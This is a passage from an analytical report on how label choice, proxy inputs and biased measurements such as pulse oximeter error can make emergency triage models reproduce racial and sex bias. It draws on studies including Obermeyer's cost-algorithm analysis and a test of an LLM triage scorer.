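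This resembles the first row of the table of worked examples, where the model has nothing that indicates a patient's group. But the researchers had screened out sex-specific conditions, which are probably the strongest proxies for sex in a medical record. A model in ordinary use would receive them. Equal averages also don't show that the scores are right. If the men really were sicker on arrival, their scores should have been more urgent, and a model that undertriaged everyone could also have produced equal averages. The researchers did not repeat this experiment on the Bordeaux records.

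### Having experts score the records again

Expert relabelling corrects the wrong scores before the model learns from them. In the worked example, experts who saw the symptoms but didn't know the patients' groups would put all 200 patients at level 2. They wouldn't need to review every record. With a perfect proxy for group, correcting 11 of the 60 wrong scores in group B would raise its level 2 scores from 40 to 51, and the model would then give the whole group level 2.

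Those 11 are hard to find. Reviewing the records where the model and the nurse disagree, as KATE's developers did, would miss all of them, because the model has learned the same error. Reviewing a random sample would work better but take more of the experts' time.

Experts who work from the nurse's notes can also be influenced by the nurse's attitude. *Words Matter* describes a 2018 experiment by Goddu and colleagues in which medical students and residents read about a patient with sickle cell disease. Those who read a version with biased language had a more negative view of the patient and were less likely to recommend opioid painkillers. Hiding the patient's race from the experts would not remove the effect of biased language in the notes.

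A hospital in Lille avoided part of this problem by recording the conversations between nurses and patients. For *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026), three senior emergency physicians scored each patient from the full transcript, vital signs and demographic data, without seeing the nurse's score or what happened later. The physicians could therefore notice symptoms that the patient mentioned but the nurse left out of the notes. They still lacked answers to any questions the nurse hadn't asked, and because they saw demographic data, their own biases could still affect the labels.

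Labels of this kind are also hard to collect. Only 657 of the department's 73,236 visits had a complete recording and data, and fewer than ten nurses had volunteered to record their interviews. The paper reports 90% agreement between its best model and the physicians, but also that the model was right on every case it had trained on and only about half of the new ones. A few hundred good labels may be too few to train a triage model but could still be useful for testing one.

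Experts can get more information by watching triage in person. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* describes a planned study at seven centres in which trained observers will record the correct level for each patient and the reasons for any error. The observers won't have to rely on the nurse's notes, but they will see the patient's skin colour, sex and manner, as the nurse does.

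### Using several reviewers

Combining several reviewers' scores, like pooling many nurses' scores, cancels out only the errors they don't share, and a majority vote can make shared errors more common. Suppose three reviewers score each patient independently, and each is right for 80% of group A and 40% of group B, like the nurses in the worked example. At least two of the three will be right for about 90% of group A but only 35% of group B. Voting widens the gap from 40 points to 54 because it makes the answer each reviewer is more likely to give, right or wrong, even more likely.

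Reviewers can also disagree so much that their majority vote is a poor label for training a model. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) took 11 intensive-care consultants' severity ratings of the same 60 cases and trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings. When the models rated 2,600 cases from another dataset, they agreed little with each other (average pairwise kappa of 0.255). A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants was worse at identifying patients who were about to die or leave intensive care (F1 score of 0.254 out of 1) than one trained on the majority vote of only the consultants whose ratings were easiest for a model to reproduce (0.438).

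Sylolypavan and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out reviewers whose ratings a model can't learn. Their results are tentative because they had only 60 training cases. The method could also be risky where bias is the concern. If one reviewer always gives level 3 to patients with nausea, a model can easily learn those ratings, so the filter would keep that reviewer and might exclude a colleague who sometimes recognized that the nausea was a sign of a heart attack.

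Discussion may work better than voting if it leads reviewers to question an error they share. *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021) found in an experiment that clinician peer networks reduced both kinds of bias. This is encouraging, but the experiment did not test triage labels. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* used expert nurses' consensus as its main reference standard, but called it "an imperfect proxy for underlying acuity" and added measures based on what later happened to the patients.

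### Correcting the training instead of the labels

Developers who can't afford new labels can try to compensate for bias in the old ones, for example by giving some records more weight. In the worked example, counting each of group B's 40 level 2 scores six times would give the group 240 level 2 scores and 60 level 3 scores. Its level 2 rate would then be 80%, the same as group A's, and the model would give everyone level 2 even with a perfect proxy. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) shows that training with suitable weights can be equivalent to training on the true labels, if the labels became biased in the way the method assumes.

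Blum and Stangl propose another method, which requires the model to have the same undertriage rate in both groups, as measured against the biased labels. A model that gave level 2 to all of group A and none of group B would break this rule, since it would miss every recorded level 2 patient in group B and none in group A. Giving everyone level 2 and giving no one level 2 both satisfy the rule, but the first contradicts 80 of the nurses' scores and the second contradicts 120. Training therefore produces a model that gives everyone level 2, which is correct.

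Both methods fail if nurses undertriage too many patients overall. If 100 patients in each group need level 2, and nurses correctly assign it to 50 in group A and 30 in group B, giving nobody level 2 contradicts 80 of the nurses' scores, while giving everyone level 2 contradicts 120. The constrained model therefore undertriages everyone. Reweighting group B to match group A would bring the weighted share of correct scores to 50% in both groups, but half the weight would still be on wrong labels.

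The methods also depend on assumptions that may not hold in triage. Blum and Stangl assume that the two groups have the same true rate of positive cases, but groups of emergency patients can differ in age and illness. They also assume that labellers' errors are random among group B's positive cases. If nurses mostly miss the patients with nausea, the group B patients they scored correctly are not typical of that group's urgent patients, and equal undertriage among the recorded cases is weak evidence of equal undertriage among the others. Developers also need to know each patient's group to apply the correction, even if the finished model does not use it.

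Correcting for bias under the wrong assumptions can do harm. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) found that standard methods for reducing bias can increase inequality if developers ignore that labels are less accurate for some groups than for others. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many common fairness measures, including calibration, treat the labels in the test data as true. Suppose a model correctly puts all 200 patients in the worked example at level 2. The nurses put only 80% of group A and 40% of group B at that level, so the model fails a test of equal calibration against their scores. Recalibrating it to those scores in each group would lower group B's predicted chance of belonging at level 2 to 40% and bring back the nurses' bias.

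## Models trained on costs, admissions and patients' own reports

Developers can avoid the label bias in nurses' scores by not training on those scores. Raita and colleagues trained their triage models on what happened to patients afterwards, such as admission or death, and the developers of TriageGO, a deployed tool discussed below, also used outcomes. Many of the outcomes in a hospital's records still depend on clinicians' judgment, although they seem more objective than an opinion a nurse formed in a few minutes. They exist only because a clinician decided to order a test or keep a patient overnight. If clinicians make those decisions differently for groups with the same needs, the new labels are biased too.

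### Cost as a measure of illness

The best-known case comes from outside the emergency department. US health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients with complex illnesses for care-management programmes, which provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital.

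The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Average scores were similar, at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients, but Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2. The researchers therefore compared patients with the same score, who should be about equally ill if the score measures need equally well in both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients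 with the same score.

The algorithm's score was roughly calibrated for cost, the label it was trained to predict. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The score could still be biased on illness because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

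The algorithm could reproduce this gap without using patients' race. Its inputs included the previous year's costs and procedures, so when a patient had received too little care, it predicted that their costs would be low again in the coming year.

The researchers then trained three new models, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

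| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the models' ability to find expensive or sick patients changed much less. A developer who compared only overall performance could easily have picked the cost model. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

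(The paper also reports that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. None of the relabelled models came close to it.)

Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. This is a bad sign for triage tools whose safety depends on a nurse noticing the model's mistakes, although a doctor reviewing a list of patients has a different task from a nurse assessing a single patient.

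Even a count of chronic conditions isn't a neutral measure of illness, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so they may have had more undiagnosed illness, and the true gap in illness at equal scores could have been larger than the count showed.

Developers are unlikely to train a triage model on cost, but they might train one on the number of resource types each patient used, since nurses already predict that number for the ESI and it is easy to extract from records. If physicians order fewer tests for one group than for equally sick patients in another, the model will put too many of the first group's patients at level 4.

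### Admission in a children's hospital

Admission looks like a better label, since a child who needs a hospital bed is usually sicker than one who can go home. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* examined 339,400 visits to a Boston children's hospital between 2019 and 2024. The hospital admitted 25.5% of White children and 12.5% of Black children, an odds ratio of 0.44. Matching children on age, insurance, neighbourhood deprivation, medical history and similar factors raised the ratio to 0.56. Also matching them on the complaint, vital signs, diagnoses and triage score raised it to 0.77.

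Black children also had lower odds than White children of getting an "emergent" score, meaning level 2 (odds ratio 0.70). Among children who got that score, Black children had lower odds of admission (odds ratio 0.86).

The 0.77 may understate the gap. If nurses underrate how urgently Black children need care, and a less urgent score makes admission less likely, then matching on the triage score hides that part of the harm. But some of the gap may reflect medical need. Black children who lived near the hospital were more likely to be admitted than similar White children, while those who lived farther away were less likely. A specialist hospital attracts complicated cases from long distances. If more of those cases were White children, and the records did not fully capture how ill they were, lower admission rates for Black children would be partly justified.

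As in the studies of nurses, the gaps were smaller where there was less room for discretion, narrowing as children's heart rates, breathing and oxygen levels became more abnormal. The racial gap was not significant among children with private insurance, which suggests that race alone does not explain the gaps.

The researchers trained gradient-boosted trees on these records to predict admission. The model had an AUC of 0.921 using information available at the start of a visit, and triage score was among its most influential inputs. The researchers also estimated how much each input raised or lowered the predictions. A non-urgent triage score lowered the predicted chance of admission more for Black and Hispanic children than for White children, while an urgent score raised it more for White children.

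Race was one of the model's inputs, so this was not a test of a model blind to race. The different weights don't mean that the model predicted admission badly. The hospital admitted fewer Black children than White children at level 2, and an accurate prediction has to reflect that. The AUC can't show whether those decisions were fair, because it is calculated with them as the correct answers.

### When an untested patient counts as healthy

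Developers could use a diagnosis instead, such as a serious infection confirmed by a blood culture. A laboratory result does not depend on what anyone thinks of the patient, but the decision to order the test might. Developers commonly label patients without a result as negative. If *y* is 1 for a patient who has the illness and *t* is 1 for a patient who gets the test, the recorded label is

label = *y* × *t*.

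An untested sick patient therefore gets a label of 0, the same as a healthy one. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have the infection, and physicians test 90 of them in the first group and 80 in the second. The second group will appear to have 11% fewer infections.

In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared laboratory testing of Black and White adults at emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor, Michigan. They matched patients exactly on age, sex, complaint and triage score, which gave them 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan. In Boston, physicians ordered a complete blood count for 63.0% of White patients and 61.3% of Black patients, and blood cultures for 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients. The gaps in Michigan were similar.

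These differences are small, though Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures. Before matching, the gap in blood counts in Boston was 9.1 points, so age, complaint and the other matched factors accounted for most of it. The researchers did not match on vital signs, so some of the remaining gap could also have been justified.

Physicians ordered troponin tests, which detect heart damage, more often for Black patients than for White patients (19.3% against 17.2% in Boston). Unequal testing could therefore make a model underestimate Black patients' risk of infection, and overestimate their risk of a heart attack, relative to White patients. A developer can't assume that a group with worse access to care will have too few positive labels for every illness.

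Unequal testing doesn't always make a model perform worse for one group. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, used proofs and simulated patients to work out when it does. If two groups have the same mix of inputs, and the same inputs imply the same risk in both, a model can't tell the groups apart and will rank patients equally well in each. If one group has more high-risk patients, undertesting that group creates a gap in performance, while undertesting the lower-risk group has little effect (in one simulation, the gap in AUC never exceeded 0.01).

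A gap can also appear when the same symptoms imply different risks, as with heart attacks in men and women. A model can avoid this gap if physicians always test the higher-risk patients within each group and miss only the lower-risk ones, because it can then still learn the right order. All of these results concern how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model could rank both groups equally well and still underestimate risk in one of them, which would matter if a hospital applied a single cut-off to everyone.

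One remedy is to train only on patients who had the test. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, explain that this can work in principle if the recorded inputs capture everything about a patient's risk. But it would discard about nine in ten of the matched Boston patients, because they had no blood culture, and leave the model few examples of the kinds of patient whom physicians rarely test.

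Their alternative starts with a model trained on tested patients and uses its estimated risks, instead of zeros, as labels for everyone else. A second model estimates how likely each patient was to be tested. The method then retrains the risk model repeatedly. Each time, it lowers the estimates most for untested patients who resemble the patients physicians usually test, because the absence of a positive result is better evidence of health where testing is common. In synthetic data and a sepsis task with simulated testing decisions, this reduced the performance gap between groups without reducing overall accuracy.

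The method can't learn about patients who had no chance of a test. It also assumes that, among patients with the same inputs, group affects testing but not illness. In an emergency department, a physician may order a culture because a patient looks grey and clammy. If nobody records that, the tested patients will be sicker than untested patients with the same inputs.

### Outcomes that triage changes

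Triage affects the treatment a patient gets, and the treatment affects the outcome, so an outcome label depends partly on the nurse's original score even when that score is not an input.

Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups arrive with the same early signs of a serious infection. Prompt treatment reduces their chance of needing intensive care from 30% to 10%. Nurses assign triage level 2, which brings prompt treatment, to 80 patients in group A and 40 in group B.

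| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Promptly treated patients who need intensive care | 8 of 80 | 4 of 40 |
| Other patients who need intensive care | 6 of 20 | 18 of 60 |
| Total | 14 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

A model that could infer a patient's group would learn a risk of 14% for group A and 22% for group B, although both would have had a 30% risk without prompt treatment. The nurses' bias against group B made its patients look riskier. If the hospital then gave prompt treatment only to patients above a 20% cut-off, everyone in group B would get it and no one in group A would. The next set of records would show a 30% risk in group A and 10% in group B, and a model trained on them would reverse the decision.

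Triage scores can affect admission in the opposite direction. An urgent score may lead to more tests and closer monitoring, and so make admission more likely. If nurses give group B fewer urgent scores, fewer of its patients are admitted, and the label makes the group look healthier than it is. But prompt treatment may let some patients go home who would otherwise have stayed. A developer can't tell from the admission rate alone which effect is larger.

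Obermeyer and colleagues faced the same problem, because the algorithm's score helped decide who got extra care. They ran checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on the health measures they used to judge the algorithm. But only 1.3% of their observations involved enrolled patients, whereas in an emergency department every patient gets a triage score, and it influences the care of nearly all of them.

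### A label from patients instead of clinicians

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a 2021 study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues as an example of machine learning developed to remedy a health disparity. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than White patients whose X-rays get the same severity grade from radiologists. One possible reason is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the pain worse. Another is that the standard grades, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations, miss some of the damage.

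Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. They developed it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295 people. The average pain gap between Black patients and the others, nearly all of whom were White, was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

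This is good evidence that a model can correct for something clinicians miss. A network trained to copy the radiologists' grades would have missed what the radiologists missed. Training on patients' reports instead let the network use relevant information in the X-rays that the grades left out. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered, since networks trained without any Black patients explained less of the gap than networks trained on equally large but diverse samples. They still explained more of it than the radiologists' grades did.

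The network may have been measuring more than damage to the knee. Dartmouth Health reported that models could use X-rays from the same collection to "predict" with surprising accuracy whether people avoided beer or refried beans. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024) found that a network could identify the clinical centre an X-ray came from more than 95% of the time. If some centres had more Black patients and more severe pain, a network could use signs of the centre to explain part of the racial gap. Pierson and colleagues found no evidence that their network depended on a single site, and its predictions still tracked pain within racial groups. Those findings make a shortcut a less likely explanation, but nobody knows which features of the knee the network was using.

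The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. That was enough to study an average difference between groups, but its prediction for any one patient could still be far off.

Triage lacks some of the conditions that made this possible. An X-ray machine records the same kind of image whatever the radiologist thinks of the patient, but a triage model relies on the nurse's questions and notes, whatever outcome it is trained to predict. An electrocardiogram is closer to an X-ray, and a model trained on the electrical trace might find signs of heart disease that clinicians tend to miss in women.

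The label is also harder to replace in triage. The patient's report is the best available measure of pain, but acuity depends only partly on pain and distress and mostly on danger, and a patient with a torn aorta can't report the tear. A hospital could still call patients a week after sending them home to ask whether they had got worse or gone to another hospital. This would catch some emergencies that it had recorded as minor complaints, but the hospital would have to reach each group equally well, or the follow-up would introduce its own bias.

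### Choosing a label for triage

The main candidates differ in how much they depend on clinicians' choices and in which patients they leave out.

| Label | Influence of clinicians' choices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ESI score | Complete, because the label is the nurse's judgement | Repeats errors that nurses share |
| Admission | Large, especially for borderline patients | Misses emergencies that staff treat and send home |
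| Intensive care | Moderate, with less discretion for the sickest patients | Prompt treatment can prevent it |
| Death | Small in the recording, but treatment affects who dies | Rare, and misses most emergencies |
| Time-critical treatment | Moderate, and smaller where a protocol applies | Misses emergencies that nobody recognizes |

Death is the label that clinicians' opinions are least able to distort, and a death soon after discharge can reveal an emergency in a patient whom admission records would count as healthy. But death is a poor label to use alone, because a patient saved by a transfusion would count as low risk. A hospital may also have too few deaths to compare groups precisely, and many deaths follow long illnesses and would have happened even with faster triage.

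Time-critical treatment comes closest to what a triage nurse needs to know, which is who can't safely wait. Sax and colleagues built much of their reference standard from such treatments. This measure works best for conditions where a protocol leaves clinicians little discretion. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* cites earlier research in which racial gaps in children's X-rays and scans narrowed when a standard protocol applied. Without a protocol, a physician who doubts a patient's account may never look for the emergency, and the patient will then have no treatment on record.

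A developer could train a model to predict time-critical treatment and then check it against deaths, including deaths after discharge. If physicians overlook emergencies in one group, fewer treatments will be recorded for that group, but more of its patients may die. If patients in that group die more often than other patients with the same predicted risk, some of their emergencies probably went untreated and were therefore missing from the training label.

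## What patient records reveal and misreport when race is left out

Choosing a better label doesn't fix problems with the inputs. Even when race is left out, some inputs can act as proxies for it. Others are less accurate for some groups, and a model that isn't given race can't adjust for that.

### Race in nurses' notes

As the earlier worked example showed, the bias a model inherits depends partly on how clearly its inputs indicate a patient's group. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how clearly nursing notes indicate race, using notes on 28,032 hospital patients in Boston and 29,807 in New York, all of whom had described themselves as Black or White. They deleted words that state a patient's race, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that could indicate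 it. They then trained models to predict each patient's race from the remaining text.

The best model predicted race with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. It relied partly on illnesses that are more common among Black patients, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, and partly on what nurses noticed or chose to write. Words for redness, paleness and bruising predicted that a patient was White. There is no medical reason for bruises to be rarer in Black patients, but nurses may miss them on darker skin. The Boston notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73, so deleting more words would not solve the problem.

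To test whether a model would use this information, the researchers ran a simulation with the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients. They assigned an imaginary condition that needed treatment to half of the patients in each group, then assigned treatment to fewer of the Black patients who had it. They trained a model on these decisions, giving it the condition and the redacted notes but not race. When the treatment gap in the training data was 10 percentage points, the gap in the model's recommendations was about 3 points, and when the training gap was 30 points, the model's was nearly 10. Hiding race probably helped, but the model still reproduced about a third of the bias.

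Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten of the redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. The researchers concluded that a human supervisor might not notice if a model was relying on race. That is plausible, but the test doesn't show that models can identify race from these notes better than physicians can. The researchers had picked four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it classified incorrectly and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model would have scored about 50%.

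Triage records probably reveal less about race, because a triage note may be a few lines long, whereas the Boston patients had an average of 24 nursing notes each, written over a whole hospital stay. In a more recent study at the same Boston hospital, *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained two models on information available at triage, including the complaint, vital signs, age, arrival by ambulance and triage score. Only one model also received the patient's race. Adding race lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. These changes would have been close to zero if the other inputs had fully revealed race.

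So a short triage record is an imperfect proxy for race. But hospitals can also connect triage software to a patient's full medical record, as they do with KATE, and the more text a model can read, the closer it is to the conditions of the 2022 study. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) notes that it is not always clear whether an algorithm is race-aware, particularly when its inputs are unstructured.

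### Details that change a language model's score

Even when a model doesn't infer anyone's race, an input can also affect groups differently if it changes the score and is more common in one group. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 such inputs on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024. For each of 220 emergency visits from Boston, the model received the patient's age, race, sex, complaint, vital signs and pain rating, and a summary of the ESI rules, and returned a score.

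Zhang then added one sentence about the patient, in a "positive" or a "negative" version, and compared the new scores with the original one. This shows how a patient's circumstances affect the model's scores, which a direct swap of race or sex does not. The table contains paraphrases of six of the pairs, with a judgement about whether each difference could matter medically.

| Detail | Positive form | Negative form | Possible medical relevance |
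|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Came by car after noticing symptoms promptly | Came by ambulance after a delay in finding transport | High, because of both the ambulance and the delay |
| Recent hospital stay | None in the past year | Left hospital within the past two weeks | High, since this could be a complication |
| Insurance | Good private cover | Uninsured, and has put off care because of cost | Some, since the illness has had longer to progress |
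| Employment | Office job with regular hours | Night shifts in manual work, with frequent fatigue | Some, since fatigue can be a symptom |
| Neighbourhood income | High | Low | Little for today's complaint |
| Buses | Running normally | Not running late at night | None |

The average score differed significantly between the two forms for about three-quarters of the 32 details. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences. Some details moved scores in the same direction in both forms, which suggests that the model was reacting to the sentence's topic rather than its meaning. Other details had little effect.

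Zhang wrote the negative forms to make patients seem more urgent, and arrival by ambulance had that effect. Zhang also names neighbourhood deprivation, earlier emergency visits and psychosocial details as sources of hidden bias. But if a sign of disadvantage leads to a more urgent score, it moves poorer patients up the queue. This is different from neglecting them, though it could still be an error because someone sicker may have to wait longer.

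Zhang treats all 32 details as irrelevant to acuity, which is too strict. A nurse should worry more about someone who left hospital last week. A patient who keeps asking for instructions to be repeated (the negative form of "health literacy") may also deserve a closer look, because the ESI handbook lists new confusion as a reason for level 2. ChatGPT drafted the sentences and Zhang edited out medical information, but some remained. The most convincing evidence of bias would be a shift caused by something like the bus timetable or the average income of the patient's neighbours.

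The ambulance result is the most relevant to other triage models, because KATE also uses the patient's means of arrival. Zhang found that White patients in the Boston data were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same triage score. A model that treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency will tend to give White patients more urgent scores, even if it doesn't use race. Age may explain part of the difference in ambulance use, since older people call ambulances more often and White emergency patients tend to be older. Removing means of arrival from the model would discard a useful warning sign, so it would be better to check whether arriving by ambulance predicts serious illness equally well in both groups.

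Every prompt in this study stated race, so the model was not blind to it. The model was also far less capable than the language models of late 2026, which may respond differently to the same sentences.

### An oxygen reading near 92%

A nurse measures a patient's oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, by clipping a pulse oximeter to a finger. The device shines two wavelengths of light through the finger and estimates saturation from how much light the blood absorbs. Skin pigment can affect the estimate, and oximeters overestimate saturation more often in patients with darker skin. A blood sample from an artery gives a more accurate measurement, but it is slower and more painful.

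Under the ESI, a nurse has reason to consider level 2 for an adult whose oxygen saturation is below 92%. Suppose two patients arrive with the same cough and a true saturation of 91%. The oximeter shows 91% for the patient with light skin, but it reads 1.5 points too high for the patient with dark skin and shows 93%. The nurse considers level 2 for the first patient and leaves the second at level 3.

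A model that isn't given race will probably make the same mistake, because it receives the same two numbers. It would also pass a counterfactual test for race. Expert reviewers wouldn't correct the label, since they would also see 93% in the record. A label based on later care might not help either, because staff who believe the reading have less reason to give oxygen or admit the patient.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured pulse oximeter error in 903 intensive-care patients in England. They tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had supplied for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic, comparing 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples. They measured each patient's skin tone with a spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies had used race or ethnicity as a stand-in.

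At the same true saturation, the devices read an average of 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. Many patients have a saturation close to the cut-off, so even this small difference had a large effect on the number of missed cases. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94% ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin, depending on the device, and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin.

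These were cheap home devices, and the patients were critically ill, which can reduce blood flow to the fingers and make the error worse, so the results don't directly apply to emergency department oximeters. But *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case about a blood clot in the lung, cites an earlier study that found a similar problem. When the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients. None of those readings would have prompted a nurse to consider ESI level 2. Black patients with readings in this range were about three times as likely to have a true saturation below 88%, and a model that isn't given race can't learn this difference unless other inputs reveal race.

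Clinicians could compensate by treating borderline readings more cautiously in patients with dark skin, but they seem to treat them less cautiously. Alsan, Einav and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician behavior when skin tone affects test results*, studied 3.5 million visits to US veterans' emergency departments between 2014 and 2018. Black patients got less follow-up care than White patients with the same reading, even though they needed more on average. Stanford University (2026) reported that the care they missed included supplemental oxygen.

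It is harder to establish how much harm the devices themselves cause. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximeter Device Inaccuracy and Estimated Clinical Impact* found that oximeters overestimated saturation by one point more in Black patients than in White patients. Among emergency department patients with COVID-19, it associated this error with a 3.1-point lower chance of admission and a 4.5-point lower chance of receiving oxygen. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that oximeters probably miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, but that there were too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions about the consequences.

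Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reported in November that sleep tests based on oxygen readings detected about 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in White ones.

Regulation has been slow to respond. According to Martin and colleagues, the international standard requires tests on only ten people and says nothing about skin tone. It judges a device by a single figure, the accuracy root mean square (ARMS), which combines the average error with the random scatter of the readings:

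ARMS² = (average error)² + (scatter)².

ARMS squares the average error, so it doesn't show whether a device reads too high or too low. Suppose a device reads 0.7 points too high on average in patients with dark skin and 0.7 points too low in patients with light skin, with a scatter of 1.44 points in both groups. Its ARMS is 1.6 for each group, but at the same true value it reads an average of 1.4 points higher in patients with dark skin.

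In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed stricter tests in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which was still a draft in April 2026. It recommends testing at least 150 people with a range of skin tones and limits how much the average error may vary between skin tones. But Martin and colleagues point out that it would let the average error vary by 1.5 points across a slightly wider range of skin tones than the one they compared. That is as large as the worst difference they found, and the differences they found led to many more missed cases.

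Manufacturers are already advertising devices as accurate for everyone. In July 2026 the FDA cleared a new Philips sensor. Pennic (2026) reported in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that it has an ARMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. The sensor may well be an improvement, but the calculation shows that this figure can't establish that it reads equally high for everyone.

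### Illnesses missing from the record

Some triage models also use the problem list, where clinicians record a patient's illnesses. When a condition isn't on the list, a model usually can't distinguish a patient who doesn't have it from one whose condition nobody has recorded. The problem of the untested patient therefore affects a model's inputs as well as its label. *Potential source of bias in AI models* cites a review that found 49 of 107 prediction tools did not account for missing data. If people with less access to care have more undiagnosed illness, these models will tend to rate them as healthier than they are.

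*Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* (Teeple, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a model patterned on TriageGO, using 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore by Black and non-Hispanic White adults. The model predicted admission, emergency procedures and critical outcomes without using race. The researchers trained it on problem lists from triage. They tested it first on similar lists, then on the same patients' lists at the end of the visit, after staff had added to them. The table shows the results for admission, where patients were flagged if their predicted risk was 20% or more.

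| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Empty problem list at triage | 35.6% | 36.3% |
| Empty problem list at the end of the visit | 24.1% | 20.4% |
| AUC, triage list → final list | 0.773 → 0.830 | 0.741 → 0.799 |
| Admitted patients missed | 41.7% → 27.3% | 38.5% → 22.6% |
| Other patients flagged | 19.9% → 22.6% | 26.4% → 31.6% |

The fuller lists improved the AUC by almost the same amount in both groups. A few other measures, including the share of patients flagged unnecessarily, changed slightly more for White patients. White patients may have been more likely to travel from outside the area, with their records held elsewhere. They were also older, so they had more illnesses to record. Teeple and colleagues concluded that missing entries were unlikely to be causing large racial gaps in this model's performance.

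This is reassuring about one hospital's delays in updating records, but much less reassuring about undiagnosed illness. The method can detect a missing condition only if staff entered it before the patient left, so an illness that nobody diagnosed would be missing from both versions of the patient's list. Black patients were more likely to leave without being seen (15.1% against 12.6%) and to go home from the emergency department (61.9% against 51.6%), so staff had less opportunity to add conditions to these patients' lists.

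The overall improvement is probably overstated as well. Some conditions began during the visit, and admitted patients stay longer, which gives staff more time to enter diagnoses, so a fuller list may partly reveal that the hospital admitted the patient. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out added diagnoses of sepsis and acute kidney injury, the two important conditions most likely to have started after triage, but other added diagnoses could still have inflated the improvement.

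### Whether a model should use race

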